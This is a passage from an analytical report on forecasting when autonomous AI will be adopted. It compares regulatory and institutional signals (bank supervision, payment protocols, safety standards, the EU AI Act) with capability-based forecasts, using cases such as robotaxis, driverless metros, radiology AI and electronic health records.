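Shapley values are a common measure of this kind. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 5% chance of default. Adding only this applicant's low income raises it to 8%, adding only the missed payments raises it to 12%, and adding both raises it to 20%. The method averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

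income = ½ × [(8 − 5) + (20 − 12)] = 5.5 points

missed payments = ½ × [(12 − 5) + (20 − 8)] = 9.5 points

Together they account for the full 15-point rise. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that missed payments mattered most, even if nobody can describe the whole model.

These explanations can be unstable or inaccurate, and there is no true answer to check them against. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines how regulators could deal with this. According to a summary by the Swiss legal centre CDBF, strictly applying existing model guidance would in effect prohibit the most advanced models, even though some of them might manage risk better. The paper proposes matching the required explanation to the importance of the use.

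The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and AI agents. The agencies called them too new and promised a request for information. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the current US administration's term for AI.

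In that framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of failure and the amount of agency a bank gives a system, rather than with the system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks. But the framework does show banks what examiners may ask, which could make a cautious bank more willing to start using autonomous AI.

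### How much autonomy UK financial firms allow

Britain has the best public series of surveys on AI in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% used AI. About 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The next survey, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (26 October 2026), reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had AI agents and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

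It would be easy to conclude that full autonomy had stayed at 2%, but the two surveys measured different things.

| Survey | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 2% fully autonomous | AI uses |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 2% have broadly autonomous agents | Firms |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 46% have agents that act within predefined rules | Firms |
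| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | About 58% give agents autonomy | Financial firms |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 7%. The regulators also warn against direct comparisons between years.

The agents counted in the 46% carry out actions within fixed rules. They may do so without anyone reviewing each case, which would make them autonomous under the definition used here. The survey doesn't show how many of them do anything that affects a customer. As an estimate of the level of autonomous AI in British finance, the 2% could therefore be far too low and the 46% far too high.

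The last row shows how much the definition matters. CIO Dive reports the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all the firms. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a global survey, reports that about 21% of firms have moved beyond piloting agents. It suggests that most of that 21% are financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

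Firms are much more cautious about consequential actions. DIGIT reports that 16% of UK respondents used agents for automated customer communications, rising to 34% when plans for the coming year are included. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

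Delays inside firms may slow AI adoption in finance more than supervisors' rules do. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants supported its principles on model risk, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. They described delays in their own firms, where risk departments were short of AI expertise and wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance. Several thought firms couldn't keep validating models by their inner workings as agents spread. Participants may have been polite about the rules because the regulator hosted the discussions, but they were specific about the delays in their own firms.

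AI systems are harder to validate when firms buy them from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. Some 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Bought systems made up 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024.

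The number of AI systems that firms rated highly important rose, but their share of all systems fell from 16% to 7% because the number of less important systems grew faster. The total must therefore have grown by a factor of more than 16/7, or about 2.3. The number of responding firms grew by a factor of only 1.7, so the average firm also reported more systems.

### Agents that make payments

The 9% covers financial firms' use of their own agents. The survey doesn't measure payments that a customer's shopping agent starts, which a bank can process even if it has no agents of its own.

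Card networks have moved early on payments by AI agents. Shops that block automated visitors need to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot, and banks need to know that the customer agreed to the purchase. Mastercard and Visa announced programmes for agent payments in April 2025. Mastercard's programme requires agents to be registered and verified, and gives them payment tokens that stand in for the card number. In October 2025 Visa added a protocol that lets an agent identify itself to a shop with a cryptographic signature.

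Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with support from payment companies, covers both assistive and autonomous purchases. In an assistive purchase, the customer approves the final basket and price. In an autonomous one, the customer signs instructions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and the agent buys when it finds a match. A count of "agent payments" that combines the two would be a poor measure of how far people trust agents to spend money alone.

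Payment network rules become contract terms faster than most standards because banks and shops agree to follow them when they join. Use began far more slowly. In December 2025, Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of AI agent transactions, while its network handles more than 200 billion payments a year. The rules came before use in this case, but on the evidence from 2025 they were a sign only of trials.

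A later signal to watch is who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Few people will let agents spend much if they can't reverse a purchase, and if shops always bear the loss, they may refuse agents. Supervisors' statements are another signal. In April 2026 the Bank of England wrote that its financial stability committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden later said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Both statements come at an earlier stage than a draft standard, so they deserve less weight.

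### Electric grids and aircraft

Infrastructure has a longer record of machines that act without review. Most of them follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, so their record helps predict how institutions accept autonomy but not how AI performs.

| System | Standard or certification | Autonomous operation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US grid control rooms | Reliability standards, compulsory from June 2007 | Certified people still staff them |
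| Solar inverters in California | Test standard UL 1741 SA, September 2016 | Compulsory in new systems from September 2017 |
| Airliner software | DO-178C, December 2011 | Airliners still fly with two pilots |
| Emergency landing in light aircraft | FAA certification, 2020 | First known emergency use, December 2025 |
| Pilotless passenger aircraft in China | Type certificate, October 2023 | First operators certified, March 2025 |

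Because people react too slowly, protective relays automatically disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and power stations automatically adjust their output every few seconds. Both practices predate the compulsory US grid standards by decades. Those standards followed a 2003 blackout that cut power to about 50 million people, and they require certified operators in control rooms. A better AI model can't replace those operators while that rule is in force, so the rule is a more useful signal than any demonstration of AI running a simulated grid.

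California's inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, are the opposite case. Older ones switched off when the voltage strayed too far, but state regulators wanted new ones to help stabilise it by themselves. They set this requirement to take effect 12 months after a suitable test standard was published, and Californians were installing over 100,000 rooftop systems a year. When the standard appeared in September 2016, forecasters could have predicted wide autonomous use starting in September 2017.

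Aviation shows why some standards cover how engineers build a system as well as how it performs. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot program. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

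DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets as many as 71 objectives for developing the most critical software. Among other things, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway" to particular lines of code. Standards bodies in the US and Europe began work on machine learning in aircraft in 2019, and the EU's aviation safety agency proposed detailed provisions in November 2025.

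Aircraft have long been able to do more on their own than regulators permit. A British airliner landed automatically with paying passengers in 1965, but pilots still supervise such landings and fly most others by hand. A Garmin system that can land a light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated won certification in 2020, perhaps because the alternative is usually a crash. Forecasters should ask what a regulator will compare a system with, since an emergency system faces an easier comparison than one that replaces two healthy pilots.

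In China, EHang obtained a type certificate for a pilotless two-seat aircraft. Two companies then needed a separate operator's certificate to sell sightseeing flights, and getting it took another 17 months.

### Driverless metros

Metros have the longest record of autonomous transport. Kobe and Osaka opened driverless lines in 1981, and Lille did in 1983. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defined grades of train automation in 2006. At grade 2 the train drives itself with a driver in the cab, and at grade 4 it needs no staff on board. The commission published safety requirements for driverless urban trains in 2009.

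The early driverless lines didn't need an international standard, because each operator could make its case to its own safety authority. The standard collected what those operators had learned about running trains without a driver watching the track, for example by using platform doors or sensors that detect people on it.

| Date | Driverless metro worldwide | Average growth since previous date |
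|---|---|---|
| 1981 | First lines open | |
| July 2016 | 803 km | 23 km a year |
| March 2018 | 1,026 km | About 134 km a year |

These totals come from the International Association of Public Transport. Driverless lines made up only about 7% of the world's metro length in 2018, 37 years after the first ones opened. The faster growth came after the standard, but cities in Asia and the Middle East were also building many new metros then, so the standard's effect is unclear.

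Nearly all of this growth came from new lines. The two best-known conversions completed by 2018, Nuremberg's U2 and Line 1 in Paris, totalled about 30 km, or 3% of the total length. On a new line, engineers can include platform doors, signalling and suitable trains from the start, and no driver loses a job. The operator in Paris had to fit platform doors to stations more than a century old, mostly while passengers were using them. It finished converting Line 1 in 2012, 14 years after it opened the driverless Line 14, and finished converting Line 4 around the end of 2023.

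The same divide exists within London. Trains on the Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, yet a driver still sits in the cab. The Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers, though an attendant travels on each train. A forecaster who knew only that automatic driving worked in 1968 would have expected existing lines to become driverless decades too early.

Forecasts for AI should likewise separate buyers who are starting something new from those with an existing operation to convert. A new online insurer can design its claims process around software, while an old one has staff, contracts and computer systems to replace. The delay for AI should be shorter than in Paris, though, because metro lines last far longer than software and cost far more to alter.

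### The EU AI Act's late standards

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its heaviest duties were set to apply later. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or serve as safety components in electricity supply. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

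European standards bodies were to turn these broad duties into tests and procedures. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The original timetable slipped in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission asks for the standards by 30 April 2025 |
| 30 April 2025 | Standards bodies miss the deadline |
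| October 2025 | First draft, on quality management, goes out for public comment |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start for uses such as credit and hiring |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for those uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in products such as medical devices |

The standards missed their deadline more than six months before the Commission proposed a delay, so anyone watching the drafting committees had good reason to doubt the August 2026 date. A forecast based only on the Act would have been 16 months too early. This is one case, but legislatures generally find it hard to enforce a duty that nobody knows how to meet.

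It is much less certain whether firms waited for the standards. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that differences between British, American and EU rules had slowed adoption, but didn't say by how much. Eurostat found that the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, before the standards were ready, which makes a general pause implausible. But most of those uses were probably not high-risk, so firms could still have held back the systems that the standards cover.

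The Act also gives suppliers a reason to release systems before its duties start, because systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Firms may also prepare for the duties early. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and concluded that policymakers can use the prospect of regulation to encourage firms to build up staff and procedures.

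The postponement can be used to test how the approaching duties affected launches of credit and hiring software in the EU. Launches should rise during the extra 16 months if the duties had been holding firms back, and slow if firms had been hurrying to beat the deadline. Comparing these products with low-risk software from the same suppliers would help to separate out the effect of better models.

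### Certificates for a firm's management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard that suppliers advertise most. An auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and corrects the problems it finds. The standard doesn't set an error rate for any product, so a certified company could still sell an inaccurate credit model. By contrast, the Californian standard tested how each model of inverter behaved when the voltage changed.

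European standards bodies wrote their own quality management standard for the AI Act rather than adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which centres on the organisation and its objectives. The Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

Age is another weakness. Management certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, but a supplier can change its model every few weeks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also think a test of a model in isolation is inadequate, because harm can come from how a company runs its systems. A management certificate covers some of what such tests miss, so it is most useful alongside evidence of performance. (Several contributors work for organisations that assess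 AI and would gain from more auditing.)

A certificate may still speed up a sale. UK firms told the Bank of England that negotiations were slow because AI suppliers didn't understand what regulated customers need, and some wanted minimum standards for suppliers. A bank that asks every supplier the same 200 questions could accept a certificate in place of some of the answers.

The certificate becomes a weaker signal as more suppliers obtain it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of suppliers that win wide use in banks hold it, and so do 75% of the rest. Holding it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2, which raises a 20% probability of wide use only to 23%. Lacking it is more informative, with a ratio of 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4, which lowers the same 20% to 9%. Large banks' purchasing terms could show whether the certificate is becoming a condition of sale.

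### When a standard comes before use

Standards that connect many organisations should be better leading indicators of autonomous use than standards that describe good practice within one, because a single buyer may be able to start without a standard. A metro operator controls its own trains, tracks and doors and has to convince one safety authority, so use came before the standard. A shopping agent has to deal with thousands of shops and banks that can't each negotiate separate terms, so common rules had to come first.

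A standard also comes before adoption when a law ties a duty to it, as California did with inverters. The lead time is then easy to estimate, unless the legislature moves the date. The EU tried something similar with high-risk AI, but set the date in advance and then had to wait for the standards.

A bank can start using internal agents on its own, and US supervisors have issued questions for examiners without making any particular standard compulsory. Standards for these agents will therefore probably describe what the first banks have already done. The share of firms whose agents act within predefined rules is a better guide to future use than standards are, but the UK survey that measures it appears only every two years. A forecaster who needs an answer before 2028 will have to rely on banks' own disclosures.

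## How capability-based forecasts compare on past technologies

Tracking permits, payments, insurance filings and standards takes a lot of work, so it is worth doing only if it produces better forecasts than watching what the technology can do. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches across many technologies. But some researchers have checked how old technology forecasts turned out, and a few technologies have histories clear enough to show when the capability arrived and when institutions made their decisions.

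### How old technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of experts judged that fewer than half came true in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, while no other field did better than about 50%.

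Albright's explanation supports capability-based forecasting. Computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily more powerful and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The need for permission doesn't neatly separate the best-rated forecasts from the worst-rated. Satellite broadcasting to homes needed government licences, yet it was one of the four best-rated forecasts. Human hibernation, one of the worst-rated, failed because nobody could do it.

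Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been badly overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, and about 45% came true. If they had given every forecast a 90% probability, their Brier score would have been

B = 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

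Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early.

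A follow-up study gives less reliable evidence that the forecasting method affects accuracy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. It counted a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts were correct. Across all subjects, forecasts based on numerical trends were correct 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The trend forecasts were correct 68% of the time in a NASA report on space and 20% in a UN report on farming, so the subject may matter as much as the method.

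Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, came closer to measuring use by judging technologies on their sales. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked 40 "breakthrough" technologies between 2001 and 2005. About a decade later, four had yearly sales above $10 billion and 14 had less than $100 million. Eight technologies that the magazine never picked, including smartphones and cloud computing, had passed $10 billion. Funk blames the magazine's poor record on its editors' focus on scientific advances. But he found the eight by looking for successes, so they don't show that another forecaster would have picked better.

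None of these researchers recorded whether a law, permit or payment came before the outcome, or distinguished fields where someone must approve use from fields that require no approval. Most also mixed forecasts that something would exist with forecasts that it would be common. Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars, which exist but are not common.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that such studies teach little about long-range forecasting. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, few state a probability, and almost none come with a simple alternative forecast for comparison. His disappointment with Mullins's study is more persuasive because he commissioned it. Researchers also disagree about how bad the record is. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises Dan Luu's argument that futurists have done much worse than some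 other reviewers believe.

### Promises about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a better test, because many executives gave dates.

| Date and speaker | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014, Elon Musk (Tesla) | Owners could sleep while the car drove in five or six years, plus two or three for regulators | In late 2026 owners still had to supervise |
| March 2015, Chris Urmson (Google) | His team aimed to spare his son, 11, from needing a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless service was open to the public by then |
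| August 2016, Ford | Robotaxis with no steering wheel, in volume, in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016, John Zimmer (Lyft) | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| October 2016, Musk | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the drive |
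| November 2017, General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, with 30 cars |
| March 2018, Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 3,000 vehicles in May 2026, and some 70,000 trips a day that November |
| April 2019, Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

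In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) tracks a similar list, with 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

All 18 predictions were too optimistic, whereas Fye and colleagues found that early and late errors are equally common. If each prediction had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of this happening would have been about one in 260,000. The predictions weren't independent, because executives watched their rivals, but the pattern is still too lopsided to be chance. These people were raising money, hiring engineers and selling cars, and an early date helped with all three. A forecaster should treat a seller's date as a different kind of evidence from an outsider's.

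Musk's 2014 forecast allowed five or six years for the technology and two or three for regulators, and his mistake was in the estimate for the technology. Most of the other promises also failed before a regulator had to make the deciding choice. These failures are therefore evidence that people misjudge whether a system works, and much weaker evidence that a working system takes a long time to spread.

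Demonstrations encourage that mistake. By the formula used earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot, a flawless 20-mile drive shows only that the car makes a serious error no more often than about once every seven miles. Human drivers cause roughly one injury claim per million miles, so a car can complete the demonstration without error and still be thousands of times more dangerous than a human driver.

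Arizona gave permission for driverless cars early, but this did not lead to wide use within five years. The state welcomed the cars by executive order from 2015 and required little paperwork. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, but the service stayed small for years. Brooks quotes an August 2025 estimate that Waymo had 400 cars in Phoenix and 800 in San Francisco, where the company had needed several permits.

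### Brooks's forecasts and the dispute over remote helpers

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a certain year.

| Forecast made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's view in 2026 | Result if cars with remote helpers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | Not before 2021 | Safe | Doubtful, because of Phoenix in 2020 |
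| The same in 10 major cities, over wider areas | Not before 2025 | Safe | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Safe, called 18 months early | Very probably right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, even in a limited area | Not before 2032 | Looks early, but people help the cars | Wrong by about eight years |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | First date safe, second in "grave danger" | Not affected |

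Several of the results depend on what "driverless" means. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but the software can request help from a person in a control centre when it can't determine what to do. Brooks thinks this happens every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. He also mentions that Waymo pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. In his view, the companies promised cars that needed no such help and haven't delivered them.

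In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) later relaxed his rule for the 50-city forecast to count cars that receive remote help. This did not put that forecast at risk, because Waymo had no realistic chance of reaching 50 cities by the end of 2027 (it had about 14 in September 2026). Under the same rule, his 2032 forecast would be a clear miss. A scorer should use one definition for the whole list, which would give Brooks a good record with one large error.

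These cars count as autonomous AI under the definition used here because a person steps in only when the car requests help. But Brooks is right that helpers affect the economics. For a rough estimate, suppose a car averages 15 miles an hour and requests help every three miles, and each request takes 30 seconds. Five requests an hour would take two and a half minutes of a person's time, so one helper could serve at most 24 cars, and most of the driver's labour would be eliminated.

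The system can fail all at once when many cars need help. By the same numbers, if all 24 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits about 12 minutes. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and the company admitted that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Forecasts of rides should therefore include remotely helped cars, but forecasts of costs or reliability should also account for the number of helpers.

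Brooks did much better than the executives because he considered the technology more difficult than they did and expected large-scale deployment to move more slowly than research or hype, not because he followed permits. His forecast of a ban on human drivers, which depended most on an institution, is among his weakest, since he now says that no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered one. "Not before" forecasts are also easier to get right than exact dates, because delay can never make them wrong.

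He has been less reliable on individual companies. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to offering a real service. By November, Tesla was running driverless cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Its 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October were only about 1% of Waymo's total, so it is too early to say how wrong he was.

In 2013, Brad Templeton, who advised Google's car project in its early years, was asked when robotaxis would reach London. He answered, partly as a joke, 22 June 2026. *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) calls this spot on, because three companies were waiting for regulators as the date approached. His date was almost perfect for the technology, but companies waiting for permission were not yet running a service.

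### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

Hinton had made a claim about capability and drawn a conclusion about jobs. Within a year or two, the capability claim looked reasonable for some narrow tasks, as researchers began to report that software could match radiologists at finding certain diseases on chest X-rays. The conclusion about jobs was wrong. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had about 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had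 spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, though he stood by the direction of his prediction.

In surveys by the European Society of Radiology, the share of responding radiologists who used AI rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024, although only about 2% of members answered the 2024 survey. Nearly all of this AI assisted radiologists, for example by flagging urgent scans or measuring tumours. One exception is Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022 to report healthy chest X-rays by itself.

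Part of the error lay in treating reading as the whole job. In a study at three Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software halved the reading time, the work per scan would fall by 18%. If the number of scans then grew by 3.5% a year for five years (an assumed rate), the need for radiologists would be

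0.82 × 1.035⁵ ≈ 0.97

or almost unchanged. If software took over *all* the reading, the figure would be 0.64 × 1.19, or 0.76, and hospitals would need about a quarter fewer radiologists. The forecast about jobs therefore depended on whether software could read scans alone, and institutions had a large say in that.

In 2016, US law required a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, Medicare paid doctors to interpret scans, and no insurer had a general way to pay for software that interpreted them alone. A forecaster who checked these rules could not have told when they would change, but could have concluded that assistive AI was much more likely than autonomous AI in the first few years, without predicting how good the software would become.

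### Electronic health records after the 2009 subsidies

Hospitals could have replaced paper records long before most of them did. A few US hospitals had working electronic systems in the 1970s. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, urged that computer-based records become standard within ten years. In 2008, only 9% of US hospitals had even a basic system.

In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that paid hospitals to use electronic records. A hospital could get $2 million a year at first, plus an amount for each patient discharged, but it had to show that its staff used the system for specified tasks. Payments started in 2011, and hospitals that hadn't complied faced lower Medicare fees from late 2014.

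| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic system | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | |
| 2009 | 12% | Law passes |
| 2010 | 16% | |
| 2011 | 28% | First payments |
| 2012 | 44% | |
| 2013 | 59% | |
| 2014 | 76% | Penalties begin |
| 2015 | 84% | |

Use was already rising before the payments, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the money caused the growth. The health researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found a useful comparison group in hospitals that the law left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption at eligible hospitals sped up from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points a year, and at ineligible ones from 0.1 to 3.3. The difference between the two accelerations is

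(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

The two groups of hospitals differ in other ways, but this is unusually good evidence that a payment changed how fast a technology spread.

In January 2009 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, predicted that about 45% of hospitals would use such records by 2019 without the subsidies and about 70% with them. It was right that use would grow, but by the survey's measure of a basic system, hospitals passed 70% in 2014, five years earlier than forecast. The office may have had more advanced systems in mind, in which case its error was smaller.

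Other government plans for the same technology did much less. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of electronic records for most Americans within ten years and created an office to pursue it, but hospitals got no comparable money, and adoption was still low four years later. England launched a national programme in 2002, signed contracts worth billions of pounds, and announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme. One difference is that the US paid hospitals once they were using a system, while England's government bought systems centrally and tried to get hospitals to accept them. Forecasters should probably give more weight to funding that depends on use.

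### Cheque imaging after the 2004 law

Banks were making digital images of cheques by the early 1990s, but they kept flying the paper cheques around the country. The paying bank could insist on receiving the original. A bank that wanted to send images instead needed an agreement with each of the thousands of paying banks.

When the US grounded all aircraft in September 2001, cheques piled up at airports. The backlog helped persuade Congress to pass a law that made a printed copy of a cheque's image legally equal to the original. The law was signed in October 2003 and took effect a year later. A bank could then send an image and have someone print it near its destination if the paying bank still wanted paper.

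The law did not require anyone to send or accept cheque images, and banks exchanged few before it took effect. By 2006, however, they were replacing about 40% of the cheques that passed between them with electronic information at some stage, and by 2009 more than 95%. The Federal Reserve cut its cheque-processing sites from 45 to one. A 2003 forecast that most cheques would travel as images within five years would have been right.

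The same banks adopted AI without waiting for Congress. Neural networks developed at Bell Labs began reading the handwritten amounts on cheques in 1996, and within a few years they were processing perhaps a tenth of all US cheques. A bank could install this software alone because it didn't change what the bank sent to anyone else. Capability was a fairly good guide to the use of the reading software but a poor one for cheque images, though both were part of the same process.

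### Six technologies compared

"Good enough" in this table means someone had shown the technology working in practice or in a sound trial. "Wide use" is defined differently in each row because the available counts differ.

| Technology | Good enough | Institutional signals | Wide use | Better guide to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic records, US hospitals | About 1991 | National goal, 2004; subsidy law, February 2009 | Over half of hospitals, 2013 | Subsidy law |
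| Cheque images, US | Early 1990s | Law signed October 2003, in force October 2004 | Over half of cheques between banks, about 2007 | The law |
| Mammography software, US | 1998, though later studies found no benefit | Payment law, December 2000 | 74% of Medicare screening, by 2008 | Payment law |
| AI eye screening, US | 2017 | Authorisation, 2018; billing code, 2021; national price, 2022 | Not by 2023 | Neither |
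| Robotaxis, California | About 2020 | Waymo's paid driverless permit, August 2023 | A million trips a month, by September 2025 | The permit |
| Scans read without a radiologist, US | Some narrow tasks, from about 2017 | No general permission or payment | Not yet | The missing permission |

A forecast of wide use within four years of a technology becoming good enough would have been wrong in every row. The institutional signals look better, with a useful date in four rows and a correct warning in radiology. But they appeared later than the capability did, and a later signal is bound to be closer to the outcome, so closeness alone doesn't show that they are better predictors.

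A fairer method is to estimate the usual delay between each kind of signal and wide use from some technologies, then test how well that delay predicts the date for another. The next table shows this test for the four technologies that reached wide use, with each delay predicted from the average of the other three. Because the dates are approximate, the prediction errors are too.

| Technology | Years from good enough to wide use | Error | Years from signal to wide use | Error |
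|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic records | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Cheque images | 15 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Mammography software | 10 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Robotaxis | 5 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 13 | 7 | 4.3 | 2 |

Forecasts based on institutional signals were off by about two years on average, compared with about seven for forecasts based on capability. But both errors were about half the average delay between the signal and adoption, so in these four cases institutional signals were no more precise relative to that delay. They are more useful mainly because they appear closer to adoption, and a forecaster who watches only capability would miss them. In 2009, hospital records software worked much as it had the year before, so a forecaster could not have seen from the software that adoption was about to take off.

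### Which conclusions survive

Four successes are too few for these averages to mean much, and the choice of signals benefited from hindsight. We now know that the 2009 subsidies mattered and the 2004 goal didn't, but a forecaster at the time would have had to judge each of them. England's programme, Arizona's order and the authorisation of the AI eye test could also have misled the forecaster. Wide use followed four of these signals, but didn't follow at least four others within five years. The proportion has no statistical meaning because the cases weren't a random sample, but it is a reason not to treat an institutional act as sufficient for wide use.

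The comparison would have come out differently with other technologies. Driverless metros ran for decades before they had an international safety standard, so a forecaster who waited for one would have been late. Capability-based forecasts would probably have done better on a list of consumer products, as the record in computing suggests.

Institutions also often act because capability has improved, as California did when it granted Waymo's permits. The two laws are better evidence that institutions have an independent effect, because neither technology had suddenly become much better when Congress acted. It passed the subsidies to fight a recession and the cheque law after an attack had grounded the planes.

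The same fact limits how far ahead such signals can help. Nobody in 1999 could have predicted either crisis, so nobody could have used the laws to predict when adoption would follow. To forecast use ten years ahead, people have to guess which institutions will act and when, and these cases provide no evidence that they guess this better than they guess capability. Brooks's forecast about city bans suggests that they may do it badly.

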